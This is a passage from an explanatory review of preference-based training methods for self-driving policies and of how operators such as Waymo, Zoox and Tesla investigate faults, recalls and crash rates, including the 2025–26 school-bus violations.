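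The software also designs the trajectories itself, using steering and acceleration that a real car could carry out. In simulated driving, this method learned the right weights faster than one that asked random questions. But it can only learn about the features on its list. If the list leaves out how well the car can see past the van, the method can't learn that pulling out blind is dangerous, however many answers it gets. A neural network can learn a reward without such a list, though it needs far more comparisons.

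### Group-relative policy optimisation

Once there is a reward, reinforcement learning can use it to change the policy. Recent driving research mostly uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to improve a language model's mathematics. One round works like this:

1. The policy plans several trajectories for the same scene.
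2. The reward model or formula scores each one.
3. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each trajectory an advantage.
4. Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a policy plans four ways of dealing with the van, and they earn 9, 7, 7 and 1. Subtracting the average, 6, and dividing by the standard deviation, 3, gives advantages of +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. Training therefore pushes hardest against the plan that earned 1. To limit how much one round changes the policy, training usually stops raising the probability of a plan once it is about 20 percent more likely than when the policy generated it. A penalty for straying from the imitation-trained policy limits the change over many rounds.

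Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the policy would normally do in each scene. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which is simpler and takes less compute.

When all the plans earn nearly the same reward, dividing by the standard deviation makes the policy learn from differences that no rater would notice. For example, two plans with rewards of 7.01 and 6.99 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if their rewards had been 9 and 1.

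### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) for language models. It starts from a fact about reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy π is related to the reward and to the original policy π_ref by

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every trajectory *y* in a scene, so it cancels out when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Engineers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the formula and never train a reward model. For a pair with a winner *w* and a loser *l*, the loss is

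−log σ( β · [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Suppose waiting behind the van is the winner, squeezing past is the loser, and β is 0.1. At the start the policy is identical to the original, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If an update then raises the first logarithm to 1 and lowers the second to −1, the policy becomes about 2.7 times as likely to wait as it was, and about 0.37 times as likely to squeeze past. The difference between the logarithms is now 2, which multiplied by β gives 0.2. Since σ(0.2) is 0.55, the loss falls to 0.598.

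With a β of 1, the same update would reduce the loss to 0.127, and more training would change the policy little. A small β therefore lets the policy move further from where it started.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it would also be 0.598 if they were −1 and −3. The policy would then have become less likely either to wait or to squeeze past, so it must have become more likely to do something that nobody compared. This is a good reason to keep some imitation learning in training, as most of the driving studies do.

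DPO is simpler to run than GRPO because it can reuse a fixed set of preference pairs. But as the policy changes, those pairs may no longer include the mistakes it makes. Some versions therefore build new pairs from trajectories planned by the updated policy.

### Human judgements

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, a method meant to give a car a particular driving style. It starts with a policy trained on up to six million samples of ordinary driving collected by the carmaker Li Auto.

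The researchers first tried labelling driving styles by hand, but this was too slow. Instead, they sorted takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", to find the kinds of scene in which style matters. One example is passing a slow vehicle by using the opposite lane. Rules then pick out the moment when the driver's speed or direction starts to change, and people check a random sample of the results. Although the classes cover both defensive and aggressive driving, the 3,835 training clips show only aggressive driving. Another 654 clips are used for validation and testing.

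TrajHF's policy plans eight trajectories for each scene, and GRPO rewards those closest to the aggressive driver's, both on average and at the final point. The method therefore mostly imitates a selected group of drivers, with GRPO in place of the usual imitation loss. Although the title refers to human feedback, nobody compares trajectories during training and there is no reward model.

In the test, five professional labellers compared plans from two models without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better matched the aggressive style. The test used 199 clips in which the original policy had clearly missed that style. The GRPO version did at least as well as the original in 75 percent of judgements, compared with 65 percent for a version that simply copied the same recordings. Ties count as successes, so the labellers may have preferred the GRPO version in far fewer than 75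 percent of judgements.

On normal test clips, GRPO also cut the average error of the plans from 1.04 to 0.91 metres, while simple copying raised it to 1.23. On the aggressive clips, though, GRPO made the plans about 30 percent less varied. TrajHF is best known for scoring 93.95 on NAVSIM's rule-based measure (PDMS), but that result isn't evidence for the preference training, because it comes from a network trained without any Li Auto data and choosing from 100 candidate plans.

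*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) makes more direct use of human ratings. It is a vision-language model with three billion parameters that first learned to drive by imitation. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on fewer than 500 of Waymo's rated scenes, using the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) as the reward. It won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99 on the private test. During training, RFS only measured how close the model's plans came to the three trajectories that people had already rated. Nobody rated the plans themselves, so any fault in the RFS formula affects the training too.

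### Pairs made by rules

A rule-based simulator can compare as many pairs of trajectories as engineers want. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used PDMS for these comparisons. Their policy chooses from 8,192 trajectories, made by grouping human drives in the NAVSIM training data. They first trained it to give high probabilities to trajectories that were both similar to the human driver's and safe according to the rules.

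DPO then refined the policy. For each scene, the researchers sampled 1,024 trajectories from the policy and chose the one with the best combined score as the winner. The loser was the trajectory closest to the human driver's among those with a PDMS below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't use the trajectory with the worst score because it might be something absurd that the policy was unlikely to do anyway. A path that follows the human one but clips the van is a more useful loser, because imitation learning barely penalises it.

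The choice of losing trajectory affected the policy's score, which was 88.8 out of 100 before DPO, 89.3 with the worst trajectory as the loser and 90.0 with an unsafe one that looked like human driving. Most of the gain came from fewer collisions, fewer departures from the road and more time to avoid other vehicles. The score for progress barely changed, so the policy didn't become safer just by driving less.

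In the same study, a policy trained only on PDMS, with no human driving to imitate, scored 87.2, below the 88.8 for the combination. Its collision score was also worse, at 95.3 compared with 97.6 for a policy that only imitated people. Shang and colleagues blame overly aggressive driving. Human recordings evidently contain information about safety that is hard to learn from the formula, even when the policy is tested on that same formula.

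In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) label trajectories individually, because a comparison doesn't show whether both trajectories are bad. They take the quarter of the policy's plans most similar to the human drive and use rules to sort them into desirable, undesirable and in between. Training then makes the desirable plans more likely and the undesirable ones less likely. If every plan in a scene is dangerous, this method can reject them all, whereas DPO would have to treat one of them as the preferred plan.

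The network's PDMS rose from 88.3 to 89.6. But the final training stage also taught it to predict the rule-based reward for every plan, and the researchers didn't report results for a version trained with only that addition, so the labels may account for less than the full 1.3 points.

### Pairs made by a vision-language model

Rules can't judge whether a car has understood a scene, so some researchers use a model that can describe it. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. A driving model plans 12 trajectories. Gemini receives images from the three front cameras, taken at the current moment and at each of the previous four seconds, along with the car's speed, the route command and a drawing of each trajectory from above. It describes the scene, identifies the important objects, predicts what they will do, looks for risks and picks the best trajectory.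 That trajectory is then treated as preferred in a comparison with each of the other 11.

The researchers tested several kinds of training on Waymo's dataset of difficult scenes. ADE is again relative to the trajectory that people rated highest:

| Training after the original imitation learning | RFS | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Copying the best-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
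| Copying, then pairs from human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Copying, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

More than half of the total gain in RFS came from copying the trajectory that people had rated highest, which needs no preference method. Training on Gemini's preference pairs raised the score by another 0.32. These pairs gave a higher RFS than pairs from human ratings, but the human pairs gave a lower error.

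Xu, Jerfel and colleagues conclude that Gemini provides a richer signal than the human annotators. The comparison doesn't establish this, because Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scene and the human ratings supplied only three. Gemini also judged the driving model's own plans, while people had rated trajectories from other sources. Either difference could explain the higher score.

A more basic reason for doubt is that Gemini's choices were barely better than the driving model's own. When the researchers scored Gemini's choices directly, the average RFS was 7.297, about one percent higher than the 7.228 for the trajectory to which the model assigned the highest probability. The model's most central trajectory, which the researchers used for their main results, scored 7.292, almost the same as Gemini's choices.

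It is surprising that training on Gemini's choices works so well when Gemini is mediocre at choosing plans. The researchers suggest that RFS hides small improvements in a single choice, since any plan close enough to a rated trajectory gets the full rating, and that the pairs teach a more consistent ranking. This may be right, since Gemini's choices did reduce the error by 8 percent. But training a model to favour one of its own plans over the other 11 may also help almost regardless of which sensible plan is chosen. An easy test would be to let the most central trajectory win every comparison. If the score rose just as much, Gemini's judgement wouldn't be the reason for the improvement.

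The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers separated the ratings they trained on from those they tested on. They list 2,037 training and 479 validation examples and describe the test ratings as held out. But training a model to copy the best-rated trajectory requires ratings, and Waymo's public training recordings have none. Five of the six researchers work at Waymo, so they may have used unpublished ratings. If they instead trained on any of the 479 validation scenes, the scores would be too high. The paper should have explained this because the largest gain in the table depends on which ratings were used for training.

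### When the policy has nothing better to offer

Preference training can make a good plan more likely only if the policy sometimes produces one. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many policies don't, because each training scene has a single demonstration and the policy learns to produce small variations on what that driver did. If the driver waited behind a van, for example, the policy may produce only slightly different plans for waiting.

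In one test, four existing driving models each planned up to 128 trajectories per scene, and the raters' scores were used to pick the best one. A car on the road couldn't choose this way because it wouldn't have the scores. Even with this advantage, all four models did worse than the human driver's recorded trajectory, which averaged a rater feedback score (RFS) of 8.13. Making a policy's best plan more likely won't help much if the best of 128 is still mediocre.

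The remedy is to tell the policy what kind of manoeuvre to plan. Software labels every training recording with one of eight intents, based on the shape and speed of the path: cruise, accelerate, decelerate, turn left, turn right, change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, or make a U-turn. The policy trains with the label as an extra input, but some examples omit it so that the policy also learns to plan without it. When the policy generates a trajectory, the software combines its predictions with and without the label in a way that strengthens the effect of the intent.

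With the intent "decelerate", the car now waits behind the van, and with "change lanes to the left" it may pass. The best of about eight trajectories matched the human driver's score. The best of 128, spread evenly over the eight intents, scored 9.14.

Lu and colleagues then trained this policy with GRPO, using two trajectories for each intent, or 16 per scene. A small network chooses the intent when the car drives. The RFS on held-out scenes rose from 7.70 to 8.21. When all 16 trajectories had the same intent, the score peaked between 7.73 and 7.99, depending on how the researchers chose the intent, and then fell. The four existing models also gained less from the same kind of training, between 0.04 and 0.32 points.

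This is fairly convincing evidence that variety matters, though the final score is probably a little high because the researchers also used their test scenes to decide when to stop training and to compare settings. They had only 438 rated scenes and kept 100 of them for testing.

The eight intents are also crude. None of them corresponds to edging out a little to see past the van, which a good driver would often do. A U-turn gives GRPO a very different action to compare with waiting, but learning that the U-turn would be worse teaches a policy little about when to pass a van.

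### Tuning to a rider's wishes

The methods so far produce one policy for everybody. But some passengers want a gentler ride than others, and the same passenger may want a faster one when late. Training a separate policy for each preference would be impractical.

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a single policy that takes the rider's preferences as input. The rider sets four weights, for comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness, which add up to 1. During training, the software picks random weights at the start of each drive, so the policy learns to drive with any combination and needs no retraining when the rider changes them.

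Across many drives in the CARLA simulator, more weight on speed made the car faster, and more weight on comfort made its movements smoother. In a right turn at a T-junction, the car's greatest sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² with all the weight on comfort and 4.2 m/s² with all of it on aggressiveness.

Surmann and colleagues protect safety with a separate core reward that the rider can't change. It penalises collisions, leaving the road, crossing into other lanes and breaking the speed limit. This division is sensible, but a policy can still accept some risk of a collision if it earns enough reward elsewhere. The aggressiveness score makes this more likely by directly rewarding strong acceleration and sharp turning. The researchers report collision rates averaged over all the settings, so their results don't show whether the car crashes more often on the aggressive setting.

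The policy is also far from usable. It completed 57 percent of its routes on average, with a driving score of 42 out of 100, and the task did not take traffic lights into account. These results show that one policy can respond to a rider's settings, but not that it can do so safely.

Most people would also find it hard to express what they want as four numbers. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets them correct the car and explain the correction in their own words. Suppose a rider nudges the wheel to the right as the car passes a cyclist on the left. The nudge could mean the car should leave more room for cyclists, keep further right in general or avoid something in the road. If the rider adds "stay further away from bikes", the meaning is clear, but the words alone don't specify how much further.

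QuickLAP uses a language model to work out which features of the reward the rider's words refer to and how their weights should change. It combines this information with the rider's physical correction in a single formula, so the car can update its estimate of the rider's wishes immediately. In simulation, it reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70 percent compared with physical corrections alone and with simpler ways of combining corrections and language. People who tried it also preferred the way it drove.

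Most of that gain may come from the language input. An earlier version of *QuickLAP* (2025) reports tests in four simulated driving scenarios, in which a variant that used only language performed nearly as well as the full method. Adding physical corrections mainly made the learning more stable, which should matter more when people express themselves poorly.

A car that learns so quickly from one person can also learn unsafe preferences, such as a rider's request to follow the car in front more closely or to stop slowing down for cyclists. Learning these preferences accurately doesn't make them safe, so any car that uses QuickLAP should check its plans against limits that no correction can change.

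### Optimising the score instead of the driving

Training a policy on a score for long enough will usually raise the score in ways that don't improve the driving. In one of the single-intent tests by Lu and colleagues, for example, the policy's score on its training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while its score on the other 100 scenes fell.

Their best policy shows a milder version of the same problem. Its average score over all 438 scenes rose from 7.37 to 8.63. If this is a simple average, the score on the 338 training scenes must have risen by about 1.5 points, almost three times the gain on the 100 test scenes. Much of what the policy learned therefore applied only to the training scenes.

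RFS makes this easier because it checks a plan at only two moments and counts only the best match among the rated trajectories. Lu and colleagues therefore changed the reward for training but kept RFS for testing. Their training reward checks the plan at each second from 1 to 5 and adds up its matches to all the rated trajectories, with more weight on those with higher ratings.

This raised the test score from 7.99 to 8.21. The extra checks didn't help by themselves, so the new weighting seems to account for most of the gain. But the weighting also leaves the policy much less free to choose a reasonable alternative, and that freedom was one of the main reasons for using ratings instead of a single demonstration. Suppose people rated three well-separated trajectories 10, 7 and 1. Under the standard rule, a plan that follows the one rated 7 scores 7. With the weighting that worked best, it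 scores only about 1.9, while a plan that follows the one rated 10 scores about 6.8.

Penalizing departures from the original policy and stopping training early also help, but they only limit the effect of a bad score and don't fix it. DriveDPO and the method by Chen and colleagues are trained and tested with the same rules, so a loophole in PDMS could raise the result without anyone noticing. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't capture every risk. A better check would be to show people plans from before and after training, without saying which is which, and ask them which is safer and which fits the style better. The TrajHF test did this, but asked only about style.

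### Rare dangers and aggressive examples

Waymo's public ratings cover only about 44 scenes in each category. These can teach a policy some general habits, but not how to respond to every kind of falling load or confused pedestrian. DPO makes this worse by weighting every pair equally at the start of training. If one pair in a thousand shows a crash and the others show slight differences in comfort, training will mostly adjust the policy for comfort.

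Engineers can give the dangerous pairs more weight or create more of them. DriveDPO creates them by searching for unsafe trajectories that look human, and a vision-language model could produce pairs for any scene without waiting for raters. But an automatic judge can miss important details. In the VL-DPO study, Gemini received one image per second, and a running child can cover several metres in that time. People should therefore check the automatic labels for the most dangerous scenes, because mistakes there do the most harm and there are few enough of these scenes to review.

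Style labels create a different problem, because a policy can match a driving style without being safe. In one example from TrajHF, pedestrians or cyclists and a parked vehicle are in the car's lane, and another vehicle is coming the other way. The original policy stays behind them, while the trained policy uses the opposite lane to go around them. Li, Ren and colleagues present this as a success because it is more aggressive and efficient. It may also have been safe, but their tests of the trained policy measure how close its driving is to that of aggressive drivers and how well it matches their style, not how often it would hit somebody.

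The labellers were not at fault, because they answered the question they were asked. The remedy is to judge safety first, as a separate step, and to exclude any recording of aggressive driving that fails from the policy's training data.

### Few closed-loop results

Almost all the gains in this research were measured in open-loop tests, so a policy could score better after preference training and still drift out of its lane or get stuck when it drives by itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test their method with traffic that reacts to the car.

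Shang and colleagues tested DriveDPO in closed loop on the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark. It completed 30.6 percent of them successfully, compared with 30.0 percent for an older method called TCP, a difference of about one route. They didn't report how the same policy did before DPO, so the result doesn't show whether the preference training helped.

PPL, a method that learns from human takeovers, provides somewhat better evidence. Adding its preference loss to plain copying nearly doubled the share of successful closed-loop drives, though only in a simple simulator.

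Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. They could test one policy before and after preference training in a simulator where traffic reacts to the car, and count collisions, completed routes and the times the car gets stuck. The simulator should be one that wasn't used in training, because driving models often do much worse in an unfamiliar one. Several of these teams work with carmakers or at Waymo, so they probably have suitable simulators already.

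## Reviewing cars in service and checking that fixes work

Every trip on a public road is a closed-loop test, but a company learns from it only if somebody notices what the car did wrong. A driverless car has no driver to take over when it makes a mistake, so its operator has to find mistakes in other ways, work out what caused them, and check that the fix worked.

### From an event to a new release

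Waymo's late-2025 account of its driving model, simulator and Critic describes the automated part of this review. The company's recall filings contain more about the people involved. Put together, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The Critic searches the driving logs for poor driving. Complaints, police citations and news reports bring in other cases.
2. A staff committee decides how serious the problem is and how quickly to act.
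3. Engineers reconstruct the event from the car's recordings.
4. They look for the cause.
5. They change the training data, the software or the places where the car may drive.
6. The new version drives in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
7. If the company's safety review approves the new version, the cars receive it in stages.
8. The Critic and the staff watch for the problem to return.

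Software does most of the searching, simulating and scoring, while people decide how serious a problem is, what caused it and whether to release the repair. The search can cover hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo's best version of the Critic is too large to evaluate that much driving, so the company uses it to train a smaller version that can.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Waymo for the material needed to reconstruct each school bus incident thoroughly. It requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, video of any help from remote staff, and a rendering of the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. With these, an engineer can tell whether a car that drove past a stopped bus failed to recognise it, or recognised it and expected it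 to move off.

Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, a large network that it adapts to each task. This saves work, but it may lead all three to make the same mistakes. If the shared model wrongly predicts when a stopped bus will leave, the Critic might rate a car's driving as good even though the car pulls away too early. Waymo's cars also run a separate check on each planned trajectory, but if that check mainly detects collisions, it won't stop a car from passing a bus without hitting anything. Reports from outsiders are valuable because they don't depend on the model.

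### Remote assistance

A driverless car can also send a person a request for help during a trip. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, defines remote assistance as information or advice that someone elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). In remote driving, that person would instead operate the steering and brakes.

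Companies emphasise this difference. Futurism quotes Moravy, a Tesla executive, as saying that the controls for starting, stopping and steering the company's cars "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". He was apparently echoing an answer from Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer.

The difference matters for security, but it makes remote staff seem less important than they are. A car may stop because it is unsure about something, then act on a one-word answer from a remote worker. That worker can't operate the brakes but still determines whether the car drives on.

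### Waymo and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it anyway.

Waymo explains the fault in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software version dated 20 August 2025 introduced a new way of predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

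Keeping out of a bus's way is normally sensible, and the older software had done it without causing this problem. The fault appeared only when the new predictions were combined with the old rule, so a test of the predictions alone could easily have missed it. The fix ranked the two rules, as a rulebook would have done, so that staying put for a bus with its stop signals on now takes priority over getting out of its way.

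Several people noticed the violations independently. On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph and continued before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo only later identified this as the first known case. In October, its engineers investigated an increase in such events and found the cause.

A news report alerted NHTSA. The agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* cites a report about a car in Atlanta, also on 22 September. That car came out of a side street, passed close to students getting off, and turned around the front of the bus. Waymo's filing gives no location for its first known case, so it is unclear whether the two are the same. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October.

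The Austin school district had the best records, because its buses carry cameras that film passing traffic. According to Education Week (2026), the Austin and Atlanta districts reported violations to the police, who issued citations to Waymo. By late November, Austin had documented 19 incidents. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, cited that number when she asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

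By then Waymo had updated its cars. Its Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. None had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and had already installed the fix. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

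The violations continued. In a letter of 20 November, the district counted five incidents that month after Waymo's software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. But by late January Waymo had at least four violations after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were operating, and says Waymo refused.

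One of the later cases had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

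The software behaved correctly until a remote agent gave it the wrong answer, so reversing the order of two rules could not have prevented this violation. Replaying old cases in simulation might not have revealed the problem either, unless the simulation included the remote staff and what they saw on their screens. NHTSA's inquiry sensibly covers systems "on or off the vehicle". Waymo could also keep the car stopped whenever its cameras clearly show an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers.

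Austin recorded another violation two days later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo had met the district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that recognising the bus's signals was also part of the problem.

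On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the 2025 remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the violations happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). But the period after the update was nearly a year, compared with about two months before it, so this doesn't show that the update made no difference. Austin counted 19 violations by 20 November and about two dozen by late January, which suggests that they became less frequent, though the later period included the winter holidays.

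Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a violation can go uncited if no camera or witness catches it, and schools close for the summer. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a cause. CBS News puts the investigation at 12 to 14 months, while the safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take up to 24 months.

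Waymo also argues that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. Human drivers commit most of the violations in Austin, which School Bus Fleet puts at thousands in the school year, but they also far outnumber Waymo's cars. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many its cars encountered.

### Failures that nobody reports

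The school-bus violations caused no crash, and nobody was in the driver's seat to take over, so a company that learned only from crashes and takeovers would have missed them.

The regulator, NHTSA, learns about crashes because companies have to report them. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. By contrast, NHTSA learned about the bus in Atlanta from the news.

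Austin was also unusually well placed to notice violations. Los Angeles's school district told Education Week that it had no documented incidents, which could mean that Waymo's cars behaved well there or that nobody recorded their violations. Most other mistakes, such as making a pedestrian step back onto the kerb, aren't recorded by anything like a bus camera.

Companies should therefore search their logs for situations as well as for bad outcomes. For example, software can find every encounter with a stopped bus and check whether the car stayed still until the bus's signals stopped. People should also review a random sample of encounters in which the Critic found nothing wrong, to find out what it misses.

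Comparing two sources of reports gives an estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 20 violations, bus cameras find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The monitoring found 10 of the 15 violations the cameras found, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all violations, there were 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different violations, so about five are on neither list.

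This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a violation more likely to be on the other. If both sources tend to miss violations at night, for example, the true total is higher than the estimate. But even a rough estimate is better than assuming monitoring finds everything. NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident, which is the information this calculation needs.

### Floods, smoke and poor visibility

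Two recalls in 2026 each followed a single event. One followed an event on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using maps and weather controls to keep its cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

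The car had detected the water, so it needed to learn when to stop, not just how to recognise floods. Restricting where the cars drive was a good first response because it worked immediately and didn't depend on a network learning the right behaviour. But it only helps with floods the company can anticipate.

Zoox issued its recall after one of its empty cars drove through heavy smoke on 20 June into a fire scene that had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and the emergency crew put out cones afterwards. Zoox investigated the cause and released new software to its 105 affected cars on 15 July (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026).

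Zoox looked for similar events and concluded that this was the only one of its kind. How reassuring that is depends on whether "similar" means other failures involving smoke or any failure at an emergency scene. A week before the recall, the head of NHTSA had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). A repair for smoke, which may be rare, won't necessarily help at other emergency scenes, which are not.

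In October 2024, NHTSA began to examine whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a supervised system that requires a person to watch the road, detects poor visibility and responds to it properly. In March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. By then NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and Electrek reports that the agency was examining six more incidents.

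CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that an update Tesla had already developed for poor visibility might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. Checking a repair against the crashes that prompted it is a minimum test, and this one probably leaves most of the problem unsolved. The crashes are also extreme cases of drivers taking over too late or not at all.

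NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations, such as running red lights, by Teslas using the same system. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles. Owners' complaints, crash reports and news stories helped to prompt the investigation. Because the system requires a supervising driver, someone is in the car who can report a violation.

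### How many miles a fix needs

A repair can fix every known case in simulation and still fail on the road. To test it on the road, a company has to drive far enough that the fault would probably have returned if the repair had no effect.

Suppose a fault used to occur at random, once per million miles on average. If the repair changed nothing, the probability of driving *n* million miles without seeing the fault is

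e^(−n)

Suppose a fault occurred once per million miles on average before a fix. If the fix did nothing, there would still be a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without the fault, so a million miles without it is weak evidence that the fix works. The chance falls to 5 percent after three million miles, so about three million miles without the fault are enough to say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower than before. If the fault occurs once during the test, the company needs 4.7 million miles for the same confidence, and if it occurs twice, 6.3 million.

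A useful repair can easily fail this test. If it halves the rate, the cars have only a 22 percent chance of driving 3 million miles without the fault. If it prevents nine events in ten, the chance is 74 percent. Passing shows that the rate fell, but the fault may still occur. To show that it now occurs less than once per 10 million miles, the cars would have to drive 30 million miles without it.

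These figures also assume that the company knows the event rate before the repair, which it can't learn from one flood or one fire. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles, has one event, is repaired, and then drives another *n* million miles without a second event. If the repair did nothing, the event was equally likely to come at any point in the *n* + 1 million miles, so the probability that it came in the first million is 1/(*n* + 1). This falls to 5 percent only when *n* is 19. After a single event, the company therefore needs about 19 million miles without another, instead of 3 million.

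For many faults, a company should count relevant encounters rather than miles. A car can't illegally pass a school bus on a road with no school buses. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If there were 3,000 encounters a week and the old software failed in one of every 1,000, it would cause an average of three violations a week. One week without a violation after a repair would then be enough for 95 percent confidence that the failure rate had fallen. Waymo should have been able to tell within weeks whether its November repair had worked, provided its monitoring detected the violations.

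The company also has to check for failures equally thoroughly before and after the repair. If a school district installs more cameras after the first complaints, the number of recorded failures can rise while the actual number falls. If engineers stop checking because they think they have solved the problem, recorded failures can fall while actual failures rise.

Simulation can provide more encounters, but they only help test the repair if the simulation reproduces the fault. Running the old software first checks this. If the old version handles every simulated bus correctly, the new version's perfect score is no evidence that the repair worked.

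### What crash rates show

In January 2026, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the basic safety question was still open. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published the best independent answer so far for Waymo.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. These include many scrapes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged that 159 might qualify, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. The researchers compared them with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same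 urban areas, leaving out motorways:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| Total | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. The mix of cities barely affects this comparison. If human drivers had spread their miles across the four areas as Waymo did, their rate would have been about 3.8. The Austin result is weak evidence because it is based on only two crashes.

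Deciding which crashes to count involved judgement, but the main result would hold even if the researchers had missed as many Waymo crashes as they counted. The rate would then have been 2.56, still well below the human rate.

The choice of roads is a bigger concern. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Waymo's cars may have spent more time on slow streets, and there are no mileage figures by speed limit to correct for this. The study also compares Waymo with average drivers, so it doesn't show that Waymo meets the higher "careful and competent" standard.

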